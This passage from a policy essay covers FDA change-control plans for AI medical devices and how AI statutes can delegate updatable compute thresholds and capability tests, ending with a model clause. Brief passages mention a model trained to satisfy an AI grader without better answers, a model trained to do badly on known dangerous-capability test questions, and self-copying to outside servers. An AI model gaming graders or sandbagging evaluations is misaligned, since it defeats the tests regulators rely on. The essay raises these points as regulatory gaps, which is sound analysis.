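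### Vetting the company instead of the product

In July 2017 the FDA began a precertification pilot. Staff would examine how a software company tested its products, handled complaints and fixed defects. Companies that did these things well would get shorter product reviews and share data on how their products performed after release.

Nine companies took part. The Paperwork Reduction Act would have required the FDA to get White House approval to collect identical information from ten or more. Staff drew on the companies and other sources to compile 250 measures of how well a company develops and maintains software, including how often it has to withdraw an update.

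The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 with a report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), which called the approach "not practical to implement" under the agency's existing powers. The FDA could not require participants to submit information beyond what was already legally required, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare. It had also limited the formal trial to De Novo applications. Any special requirements it set for a participant's device would have applied to every later device that claimed to be equivalent, including those from unvetted companies. The FDA said it needed new legislation, and at least one expert had warned of this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

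The FDA also found that vetting a company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, so legislation alone would not have been enough. A well-run company can still build software that misses tumors in types of patients not represented in its training data.

### What Congress authorized

Three months later Congress passed a narrower measure, adopting an idea the FDA had proposed in a 2019 discussion paper. Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a company describes changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If a later change is "consistent with" the plan, the company needs no new application. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must respect express delegations like this one.

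The statute, *U.S. Code § 360e–4*, sets a few limits. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot get a poor product onto the market by promising to improve it. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the earlier device it was compared with to get clearance. If another company later uses the cleared device as a predicate, it must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the first company changed on its own under a plan.

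Section 515C covers 510(k) clearance and premarket approval but doesn't mention De Novo classification. The FDA authorizes plans for De Novo devices under the section on classification, which is a less explicit basis. A court may never consider whether that basis is sufficient, because the company that asked for the plan has no reason to challenge it.

The FDA has carried out the law through guidance and individual decisions. It published draft guidance in April 2023 and the first final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), twenty months later. The current version, reissued in August 2025, keeps the same three-part plan. Guidance is not legally binding, but a plan becomes part of the device's authorization once the FDA accepts it. A company that departs from its plan is generally selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which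 the FDA can ask a court to seize. The agency can therefore revise its guidance without a rulemaking, and a new administration that withdrew the guidance would not cancel plans already in force.

### What a plan contains

1. *Description of modifications.* The company lists each planned change, how often it expects to make it, and whether every customer will get the same version. It also states whether people will approve each update or the software will update itself. The FDA will consider plans for self-updating software but wants limits on how far it can change. It recommends a small number of specific changes that the company can test.
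2. *Modification protocol.* For each change, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and tell users. It must keep the test data separate from the training data and fix the passing scores in advance. If a change fails for good, the company records the failure and does not release it.
3. *Impact assessment.* The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, including the risk that one change undermines another.

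The plan can cover retraining to improve accuracy, new sources of the same kind of data, and sometimes better performance for a particular group of patients. The changes must keep the device within its intended use and, in general, limited to the conditions and patients the FDA authorized it for.

### Retraining a feeding-tube detector

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads hospital patients' chest X-rays and moves an image up the radiologist's queue if a feeding tube looks misplaced. Its maker wants to retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and work with more X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones below are invented.

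The original software catches 85% of misplaced tubes. The plan requires a retrained version to catch at least 90%, with a 95% confidence interval that stays above 85%. It may wrongly flag no more than 12% of correctly placed tubes, because software could otherwise meet the detection target by flagging every image. On each new type of X-ray machine, the retrained version must catch at least 88% of misplaced tubes.

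The company tests the retrained model on 1,000 X-rays that were not used to develop it, 200 of which show a misplaced tube. The model catches 184 of the 200, or 92%, with a confidence interval that starts at about 87%. It wrongly flags 88 of the other 800, or 11%. The update passes, and the company can release it once it updates the labeling and tells users. The company keeps the test records but doesn't send the FDA a new application.

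| What the company wants to do next | Result | What the plan allows |
|---|---|---|
| Support a first new X-ray machine | Catches 91% | Release without an application |
| Support a second new machine | Catches 84% | No release |
| Also detect collapsed lungs | As accurate as the tube detector | New application, because the plan never mentioned collapsed lungs |
| Have one radiologist label the test images instead of the three the plan promised | Passes | Very likely a new application, because the company did not follow its protocol |

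The company may repeat a failed test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted images. Otherwise it has to improve the model or leave the second machine out.

The FDA draws a similar line for a program that analyzes photographs of skin lesions. The program could move to new smartphones if their cameras met the plan's minimum specifications, but a version that used a thermal camera or gave its analysis directly to patients would need a new application.

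Companies have begun to use these plans. Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was updated under a plan included in its original authorization. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to reach the same overall targets as the original, and the company checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

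In its guidance, the FDA asks companies to compare each new version with both the last one and the original. If companies compared it only with the last one, and each update could be two percentage points worse, five updates could take the tube detector from 85% to 75% without any update failing its test.

### How many devices carry plans

Most companies have not asked for a plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of 168 devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7%.

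The counts are hard to reconcile. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, found 22 radiology devices that got plans in 2025. Adding the 28 from 2024 gives 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Poor records may be part of the reason, since the preprint also reports that the FDA's database and published summaries disagreed for 9 of the 34 radiology devices it studied. The true share of devices with plans is probably low, and the preprint suggests it is rising in radiology.

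Dabek and colleagues say the low figure may be a missed opportunity and conclude that researchers have not yet identified the barriers. One likely barrier is that a company must know what it will change and how it will test the change before its first product is on sale. A company that makes only minor updates also has little use for a plan, because small changes never needed an application.

The public can see only part of each plan. In Dabek and colleagues' sample, 72% of the plans publicly reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users. In the radiology preprint, public documentation scored an average of 5 out of 8. None of the summaries it reviewed described continuous monitoring or specified what drop in performance would trigger retraining. The FDA lets companies withhold trade secrets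 from these summaries, so some full plans may contain both.

### Old comparisons and weak monitoring

Critics object first that a device can get 510(k) clearance because it resembles an older one, often without a trial on patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only 3 of 1,357 authorized AI devices for clinical effectiveness, as HealthDay (2026) reports. A change plan has the same weakness. If the FDA cleared the tube detector on stored X-rays alone, each update has to pass the same kind of test, and nobody learns whether patients do better.

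Recalls give some support to the concern. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of the 950 AI devices authorized through November 2024 had been recalled, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 devices and found that missing information about clinical studies was associated with a higher chance of recall. Neither source compares devices with and without change plans, so this evidence cannot show whether plans make recalls more or less likely.

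The second criticism is that the FDA learns too little about devices after their release. Its guidance expects companies to monitor their devices, but its questions let them explain why they don't need a plan for monitoring performance in real use. Section 515C lets the FDA require notice when a device "does not function as intended" under its plan, but this helps only if someone is checking how the device performs. The statute doesn't mention regular performance reports. The precertification pilot had explored collecting such data continuously, but Congress did not include that in the statute.

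Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that a lack of public evidence does not prove that the FDA is failing to act, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Manufacturers send the agency reports that clinicians cannot see, and journals and insurers can also demand better evidence. The FDA has also refused a request for an exemption from 510(k) review for software that detects abnormalities in medical images. Some people think the agency's present powers are adequate. Congress seems less sure, because it ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new authority to monitor AI devices after release.

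### When nobody can list the uses

A chatbot that answers patients' questions is much harder to fit into a plan than a tube detector. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. In August it published a discussion paper on such devices, which it said would inform its approach (FDA, 2026). In the paper, the agency acknowledges that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for ordinary testing, as quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

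According to the law firm Katten, the paper suggests treating the software somewhat like a doctor in training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in a clinic. Requirements would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports organizing risk this way but asks for refinements. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper is not even draft guidance. The FDA's paper also drew more than 500 comments with competing advice (RAPS's *GenAI*).

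Testing free-form answers also requires grading them, and companies increasingly use another language model to do it. The FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for such graders, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a model helped select. That seems sensible, since a company could otherwise train its chatbot to score well with the grader without giving better answers, but nobody has tested how well the proposal would work.

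A company may also lack control over the AI model its product depends on. Suppose a company builds a chatbot for surgery patients on a model it rents from a large AI developer. Its plan allows at most 10 dangerous answers to 2,000 test questions. The developer replaces the model, and the chatbot now gives 25. Under the plan, the company cannot release the new version, but if the developer has shut down the old one, the company must either withdraw its product or break its plan. The FDA's paper proposes that AI developers could file confidential information about their models with the agency (Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026)). Such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device company would remain responsible for safety, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The file would not keep the old model available either,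 though a contract could require the developer to do so.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. A provider that defines future changes during its first assessment does not need a new assessment when it makes them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't settle how detailed the definition must be.

For general-purpose models outside medicine, the testing protocol would work better than the list of uses. A regulator could not approve everything a model might do, but it could approve a test and a passing score for one danger, such as helping someone make a pathogen. Developers could then release any later version that passed, with no further review. This would be stricter than the frameworks in California and Illinois, which no official has to approve.

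The FDA's outer boundary would be much harder to copy for general-purpose models. The maker of the tube detector must apply again before it can sell the software as a detector of collapsed lungs, so the agency learns of the new ability before doctors rely on it. People can use a general-purpose model's new ability even if the developer never advertises it. Users may discover the ability before the developer does, and if the plan tests only for known dangers, a version with that ability would pass the tests.

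## Writing a delegation that can be updated and defended

The FDA can approve a device's future changes because Congress explicitly gave it that power. Legislators could likewise write into AI statutes who may change the definitions, how far and on what evidence. Most AI laws do not do this, although the techniques are mostly older than AI. Only the legislature can change California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New York's office may adopt rules "as needed" but would have to argue in court about what that covers.

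### Naming AI and the question

A statute that told the Commerce Department to "make artificial intelligence safe" would name AI without specifying the department's powers. A judge would have to decide whether those words allow licenses or shutdown orders, and developers would argue that each raises a major question. Congress could instead write that the department "shall set by rule the number of training operations above which this act covers a model," which delegates one specific decision. The department could act just as fast under this wording and would have much less to prove in court.

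*The Post-Chevron Working Group Report* (Schmitt, 2025), a well-known guide for congressional staff, recommends nearly the opposite. It gives the Missouri senator's own views after he led a group of twenty Republican senators that studied *Loper Bright*. He advises staff to search their drafts for phrases such as "as defined by the Secretary," "appropriate" and "reasonable," and remove them, because courts treat them as permission for the agency to choose. A drafter who wants the agency to choose can include the phrases he lists.

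Schmitt prefers statutes that set numbers, such as a Clean Air Act provision that allows leaks from no more than 8% of the doors on a set of coke ovens. He contrasts it with a provision that lets the EPA regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary." The coke-oven limit leaves little room for dispute and suits equipment that changes slowly, but a number for AI training could be wrong within a year. Congress can combine the two approaches by writing the number itself and naming the official who may change it.

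### Limits above and below

*Consumers' Research* requires a general policy and boundaries, but not a numerical cap. Numerical limits are still useful because, if the statute lets the department move the threshold only between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> operations, challengers cannot claim that the department might regulate every chatbot or exempt the whole industry.

The range Congress sets can also become outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, it will fall from 10<sup>26</sup> operations today to the floor of 10<sup>24</sup> in a little under seven years. If it falls to a third every year, it will reach the floor in just over four. Congress would then have to act again, so it should choose the range with some idea of when it expects to revisit the subject.

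### Duties that start without the agency

Agencies often miss their deadlines. California's privacy agency was late with nearly everything, and Colorado's attorney general wrote no rules under the 2024 law. A statute is safer if companies can comply with its basic duties before any rule exists. For example, companies can follow a duty to report incidents within 72 hours with little explanation, but a duty to test "adequately" gives them little guidance until someone defines the word.

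In 1984 Congress banned the disposal of listed hazardous wastes on land from fixed dates unless the EPA had set treatment standards by then. This gave industry a reason to want the rules on time, and the agency largely kept to the schedule. An AI law could likewise impose a strict default until the agency adopts a more precise rule.

Broad duties are also useful while the technology is young. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin mainly with high-level principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and move toward specific rules as they learn more. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. This advice assumes that regulators are better at judging company practices than at writing detailed rules. It also requires a regulator with enough staff to watch closely. A court may be reluctant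 to fine a company for breaking a principle that nobody had explained.

### Reviews on a schedule

Scholars of risk regulation use the term *planned adaptation* for programs that both revise their rules when knowledge improves and pay for the research that improves it. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American safety and environmental programs in 2010 and found few that did both. Their main example was the EPA's limit on fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to review this limit every five years with the help of an outside scientific committee.

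The act called for nine reviews from 1980 to 2020, but the EPA completed only five, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020. It finished a reconsideration of the last one in 2024. Even so, the standard changed several times, which is more than most rules do. A health group had to sue to get the 1997 decision, and the lawsuit worked because the act set a date. An AI statute that only tells an agency to review its rules "regularly," as California's auditing act does, sets no date that anyone can enforce.

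Wendy Wagner and three colleagues studied three federal agencies and found in 2017 that they often revised rules voluntarily, frequently because the companies they regulate asked. That is encouraging, but companies seldom ask for stricter rules, so a statutory schedule matters most for updates that nobody in the industry wants.

### Capability triggers and interim rules

Because AI progress doesn't follow a schedule, a statute can also tie reviews to measurements. For example, it could require the agency to decide within 60 days whether to lower the threshold if a model below it gives expert-level answers on a standard test about pathogens. An automatic change would be faster but riskier, because whoever ran the test would in effect change the law, and a company could become covered because of a result it had no chance to dispute. Requiring the agency to decide and give reasons keeps an official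 responsible for any change.

Interim rules can fill the gap while the agency goes through the ordinary procedure. Congress can let the agency issue them without showing good cause, but it must do so expressly, because a later statute cannot override the APA's procedures by implication. An interim rule also needs an expiry date, or it will probably become permanent, as many federal ones have.

### Borrowing standards from private bodies

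An agency can adopt a technical standard *by reference*, which makes a document written elsewhere part of its rule. This saves drafting time, but federal regulations limit the adoption to one edition. When the standards body publishes a better edition, the agency must amend its rule. Adopted standards can therefore become badly outdated. In the early 1970s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted hundreds of exposure limits for chemicals, most of them from a list that private experts had published in 1968. It tried to update them together in 1989, but an appeals court struck down the new rule in 1992 because the agency had not justified each limit separately, and most of the old limits still apply.

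A law can avoid this problem by referring to whatever edition is newest, as Texas does with NIST's risk profile. This is fairly safe when a public agency writes the document and the reference offers companies a defense, but much less safe when a private body writes duties that bind everyone. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Under this principle, called *private nondelegation*, a private body may advise or propose, but a government agency has to be in charge.

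In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for horse racing. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this gave the FTC too little control. Congress then let the FTC change the authority's rules or write its own, and another appeals court upheld the revised law. Judges still disagree about the authority's enforcement powers. It follows that a private auditor's AI test can become a legal requirement only if officials can reject or rewrite it, which takes staff who understand the test.

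### Sunsets and severability

An expiry date puts the burden on whoever wants the rule to continue. That works for an interim rule because the agency can replace it. An expiry date for the entire law is riskier because its opponents can end it by blocking a renewal vote.

A *severability clause* says that if a court strikes down one part of a statute, the rest stays in effect. Including one adds no delay. When the Supreme Court struck down the robocall exemption for government debt collectors in 2020, it kept the general ban on robocalls, partly because the statute had such a clause. An AI statute should also specify which number applies if a court rejects an updated number. Otherwise, developers may argue that no number applies.

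### How the EU amends its AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these techniques. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is among the most capable, and its developer must then assess serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may change this threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. A change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power, which lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes this.

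Congress could not copy that veto, because the Supreme Court rejected one-house vetoes in 1983. Congress could copy two other features. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as equal in capability to those above it, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that its model is not that capable. The Commission can also add uses to the act's list of high-risk AI systems, but only in the eight areas the act already names, such as employment and education, and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed.

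As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed either the threshold or the list. It has relied on guidance instead, including July 2025 guidelines on how to count training computation. The main revision, a delay to the duties for high-risk systems, went through the legislature. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed and the Commission's own guidance were both late. The Commission had power to change the list and the threshold but not the starting date, so it proposed a new law in November 2025. In 2026 legislators postponed the duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

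The EU's drafters expected the technology to change faster than the law, but the standards were slow to arrive. Colorado's attorney general had the same trouble with his January deadline. A drafter can plan for such delays by letting the agency postpone a duty once, for a limited time, if the standards that duty depends on are not ready.

### What the federal bills of 2026 would delegate

Congress has considered several AI bills that differ mainly in what they leave to agencies. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities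 of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her.

The June draft would write the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and have it license private verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to hire a verifier to check that they had adequate safety plans and followed them. The draft would also override state laws aimed at AI development, but only for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). After that, states would regain their power unless Congress acted.

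On July 23 the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill with four other members, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It was still in committee in September (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses many of the techniques above. A new under secretary of commerce would have to write minimum requirements for safety plans within 180 days, using notice and comment, and review the requirements every year. Large developers would have to publish a plan covering nine listed subjects within a year, even if the requirements were late.

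The duty to hire a licensed verifier has no such protection. It would begin a year after the under secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on the work, so it would never begin if the licensing rules never appeared. The 180-day deadline is also optimistic, because it is well below the average time for a federal rulemaking and the under secretary's office doesn't exist yet. *The June draft* would have authorized $100 million a year and special hiring powers for CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill, by contrast, does little more than define the new position.

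The under secretary could raise the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that sets the bill's scope but could not lower it. The bill directs her to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency," which would normally be a reason to lower it. The dangerous model in the California example, trained with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would remain outside the bill whatever she found.

The bill also has a numbering error, much like Colorado's. Its section on thresholds refers to definitions by letter, although the bill numbers them. The twelfth letter matches the twelfth definition, "frontier model," so a judge would probably correct the mistake, but Congress could more easily fix it first.

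The bill's strongest power would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, after which the developer could go to court. An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, a sensible precaution against evasion. But it could apply only to a model above the threshold or a model descended from one, so the secretary could not stop the smaller model either.

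Senate negotiators are considering a broader power. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers could challenge a block in federal court. By mid-September the negotiators had not published the text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

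Other bills differ most on who defines the covered models. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have had the Commerce Department only recommend changes every two years, much as California's does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would instead order a cabinet secretary to set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation. Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

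| Proposal | Main power delegated | Most exposed point in court |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI licenses private verifiers | Whether officials control the verifiers' judgments |
| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary sets minimum safety plans; secretary suspends models | How far "minimum requirements" can go |
| Senate draft | Government blocks unsafe models | Whether the final text defines "unsafe" |
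| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary decides which models to cover | Whether "significant risks" gives enough guidance |

None of these would face the objection that defeated the Clean Power Plan, since each grants its main power explicitly. The FRONTIER Act would probably survive a nondelegation challenge too. It defines catastrophic risk much as New York's act does, with minimum figures for casualties or damage and a list of ways a model could cause them. Its verifiers only write reports and recommend corrections, while officials grant the licenses, issue the orders and seek the fines, so the private nondelegation claim looks weak.

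The bill's minimum requirements are more open to attack. They must "at a minimum" address the nine subjects, but the bill sets no upper limit on what the under secretary can require. If she required every plan to include a one-hour shutdown procedure, developers would argue that the bill lets companies choose how to respond to incidents, and that Trahan's own summary calls the rulemaking power "narrow." A sentence listing what the rules may and may not require would settle the question.

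The Senate draft has more at stake, because a power to block a release is close to a licensing system. If the final text lets officials stop any "unsafe" model, the principle in *Consumers' Research* that broader powers need firmer guidance would count against it. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has described the aim as preventing catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. Writing that aim into the text would make the power narrower and much easier to defend.

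### A model clause

The clause below is for an imaginary federal act that requires developers of covered models to test them for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan and report incidents. The clause deals only with which models are covered.

1. *Definition.* A "covered model" is an AI model, or a group of models offered to work together, trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or another number set under paragraph 2. It also includes any model designated under paragraph 3.
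2. *Changing the number.* The Secretary of Commerce shall set the number, by rule, at the level that best identifies models able to give expert-level help in making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. It may not be below 10<sup>24</sup> or above 10<sup>28</sup>. The Secretary shall define by rule how to count operations, including those used to generate training data.
3. *Designation and exemption.* The Secretary shall adopt, by rule, a test of that ability and a score that shows it. The Secretary shall designate any smaller model that reaches the score when run with the tools and computation its users can obtain, and may exempt a larger model that does not. The developer shall have 14 days to respond before a designation.
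4. *Interim number.* If the Secretary publishes evidence that several models below the number have reached the score, the Secretary may lower it at once, without regard to section 553 of title 5. The interim number lapses after one year. Only a final rule, made after notice and comment, may raise the number.
5. *Transition.* The developer of a newly covered model shall report incidents immediately and has 180 days to meet its other duties.
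6. *Review.* The Secretary shall review the number and the test every year and publish the decision with the evidence, even if nothing changes. A state attorney general may sue if a review is late.
7. *Fallback.* If a court or Congress cancels a number, the last valid number applies. Cancellation does not prevent the Secretary from setting a different one.
8. *Challenges.* A challenge to a rule under this section must begin within 60 days of publication, in the federal appeals court in Washington. Nobody may raise it later as a defense to enforcement.
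9. *Severability.* If a court holds one paragraph invalid, the others remain in force.

Paragraph 8 avoids the late lawsuits that *Corner Post* allows, and the justices in *McLaughlin* left room for statutes that expressly bar challenges during enforcement. Paragraph 7 is included because an agency may not reissue substantially the same rule after Congress cancels it, and developers would argue that any new threshold was the same rule.

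### The clause in court

Suppose the Secretary finds that three models trained with about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations have reached the score. She publishes the results and lowers the number to 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> the same day. A company with a translation model just above the new number sues a month later.

The company's challenge is timely. The major questions doctrine does not help it, because Congress expressly gave the Secretary power over this number. The purpose and the range should satisfy *Consumers' Research*, and 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> is well within the range. The Secretary also had express permission when she skipped notice and comment.

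The company's remaining objection would be to her evidence. It would argue that three models are too few, that the test rewards memorized textbook answers, or that her number covers harmless software like its own. A court would defer on these points if she had addressed them, and it would notice that the company could have asked for an exemption. If she had published a score without explaining how the testers got it, she could lose. The number would then go back to 10<sup>26</sup>, but she could still designate the three dangerous models one by one.

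The company has a better legal argument if the dispute is about what the words cover. Suppose one of the three models gives no scientific help but is very good at finding suppliers who ask no questions. A judge would decide independently whether that is "expert-level help in making" a weapon, and the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on the Sentencing Commission suggests that an express delegation would not protect the Secretary's answer. Congress could avoid this dispute by adding "or obtaining" to the clause. Schmitt advises drafters to imagine how a creative agency would stretch each word, and they should do the same for a creative developer.

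Developers could also bring a First Amendment claim against the duty to publish safety plans. No wording of the delegation can prevent that.

### A model that evades the old definition

The smaller model in the California example, trained partly on text from a much larger one, shows roughly how much faster the clause could work. If the clause had been in force when the company released the model in February 2027, the Secretary could have run the test in March, given the company its 14 days and designated the model in April. Under California's law, a correction that waited for the state's yearly report would have taken 23 months.

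The company might instead train a model with only 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and sell customers enormous amounts of computation per question. Counting training operations would not catch this, but the test would, because paragraph 3 requires testers to use the computation that customers can buy. The company could also sell five small models that work together, which is why paragraph 1 mentions groups. Or it could train the model to do badly on the known test questions. The Secretary could then change the test, but she would need an ordinary rulemaking unless the rule let her keep the questions secret and replace them freely.

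Two gaps would remain. If the company had already published the model's weights, designating the model could not bring back the copies, although the developer would still have to file reports. The clause also covers only three kinds of weapons, so a model that could cripple a power grid or copy itself to outside servers would not be covered unless it was large. Congress could add those dangers to the list, but writing "other serious risks" instead would make the clause much harder to defend.

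### Capture, instability and elected control

The companies could end up steering the Secretary. They know more about the models than she does, and Wagner's finding that companies prompt many revisions suggests that they would be the source of the pressure. The clause makes favors harder to hide because she can raise the number only through a public rulemaking and must publish test results with each yearly decision. Nicholas Caputo makes a related point about agencies generally, that courts can require reasons and a record even when they cannot judge whether an expert's decision was correct (Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*).

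These safeguards do little if the Secretary has to rely on the industry for experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that the government should do the checking first, because an independent private market for it does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar case in assessing a framework under which CAISI would test models before release. It argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from nothing. It also warns that if companies can release a model whenever the evaluator misses a deadline, the requirement is only as strong as the evaluator's staff. The model clause also depends on staff, because the Secretary cannot designate anything if she cannot run the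 test.

Developers would object that they cannot plan a year-long training run around a number that may change suddenly. The complaint is fair, and the 180-day transition only partly addresses it. The range lets them plan for the worst case, and a company just below the current number would be wise to prepare anyway. The cost of complying depends on the duties. Reporting incidents on short notice costs little, but rebuilding a data center's security is expensive, so an act with heavier duties would need a longer transition. The record on air pollution suggests that agencies are more likely to revise too seldom than too often.

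Schmitt's objection is more basic. He thinks elected legislators should weigh costs and benefits themselves and leave agencies "nothing more than ministerial duties." He is right about some choices. Which harms justify regulation and whether the government may block a release are questions of value, so Congress should answer them in the statute, just as Colorado's legislators should have chosen their own threshold for influence. But how many computing operations it currently takes to produce a model that can help make a virus is a question of fact, and the answer changes even when Congress doesn't act.

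Requiring a vote on every new number, as under the state ratification laws, would bring back the delay that the delegation was meant to remove. A vote makes more sense for a number outside the range. If the Secretary concluded that the number should fall below 10<sup>24</sup>, she could send Congress a bill, and the act could guarantee it a floor vote within 60 days. At the rates of progress assumed earlier, that vote would come four to seven years after the act passed.
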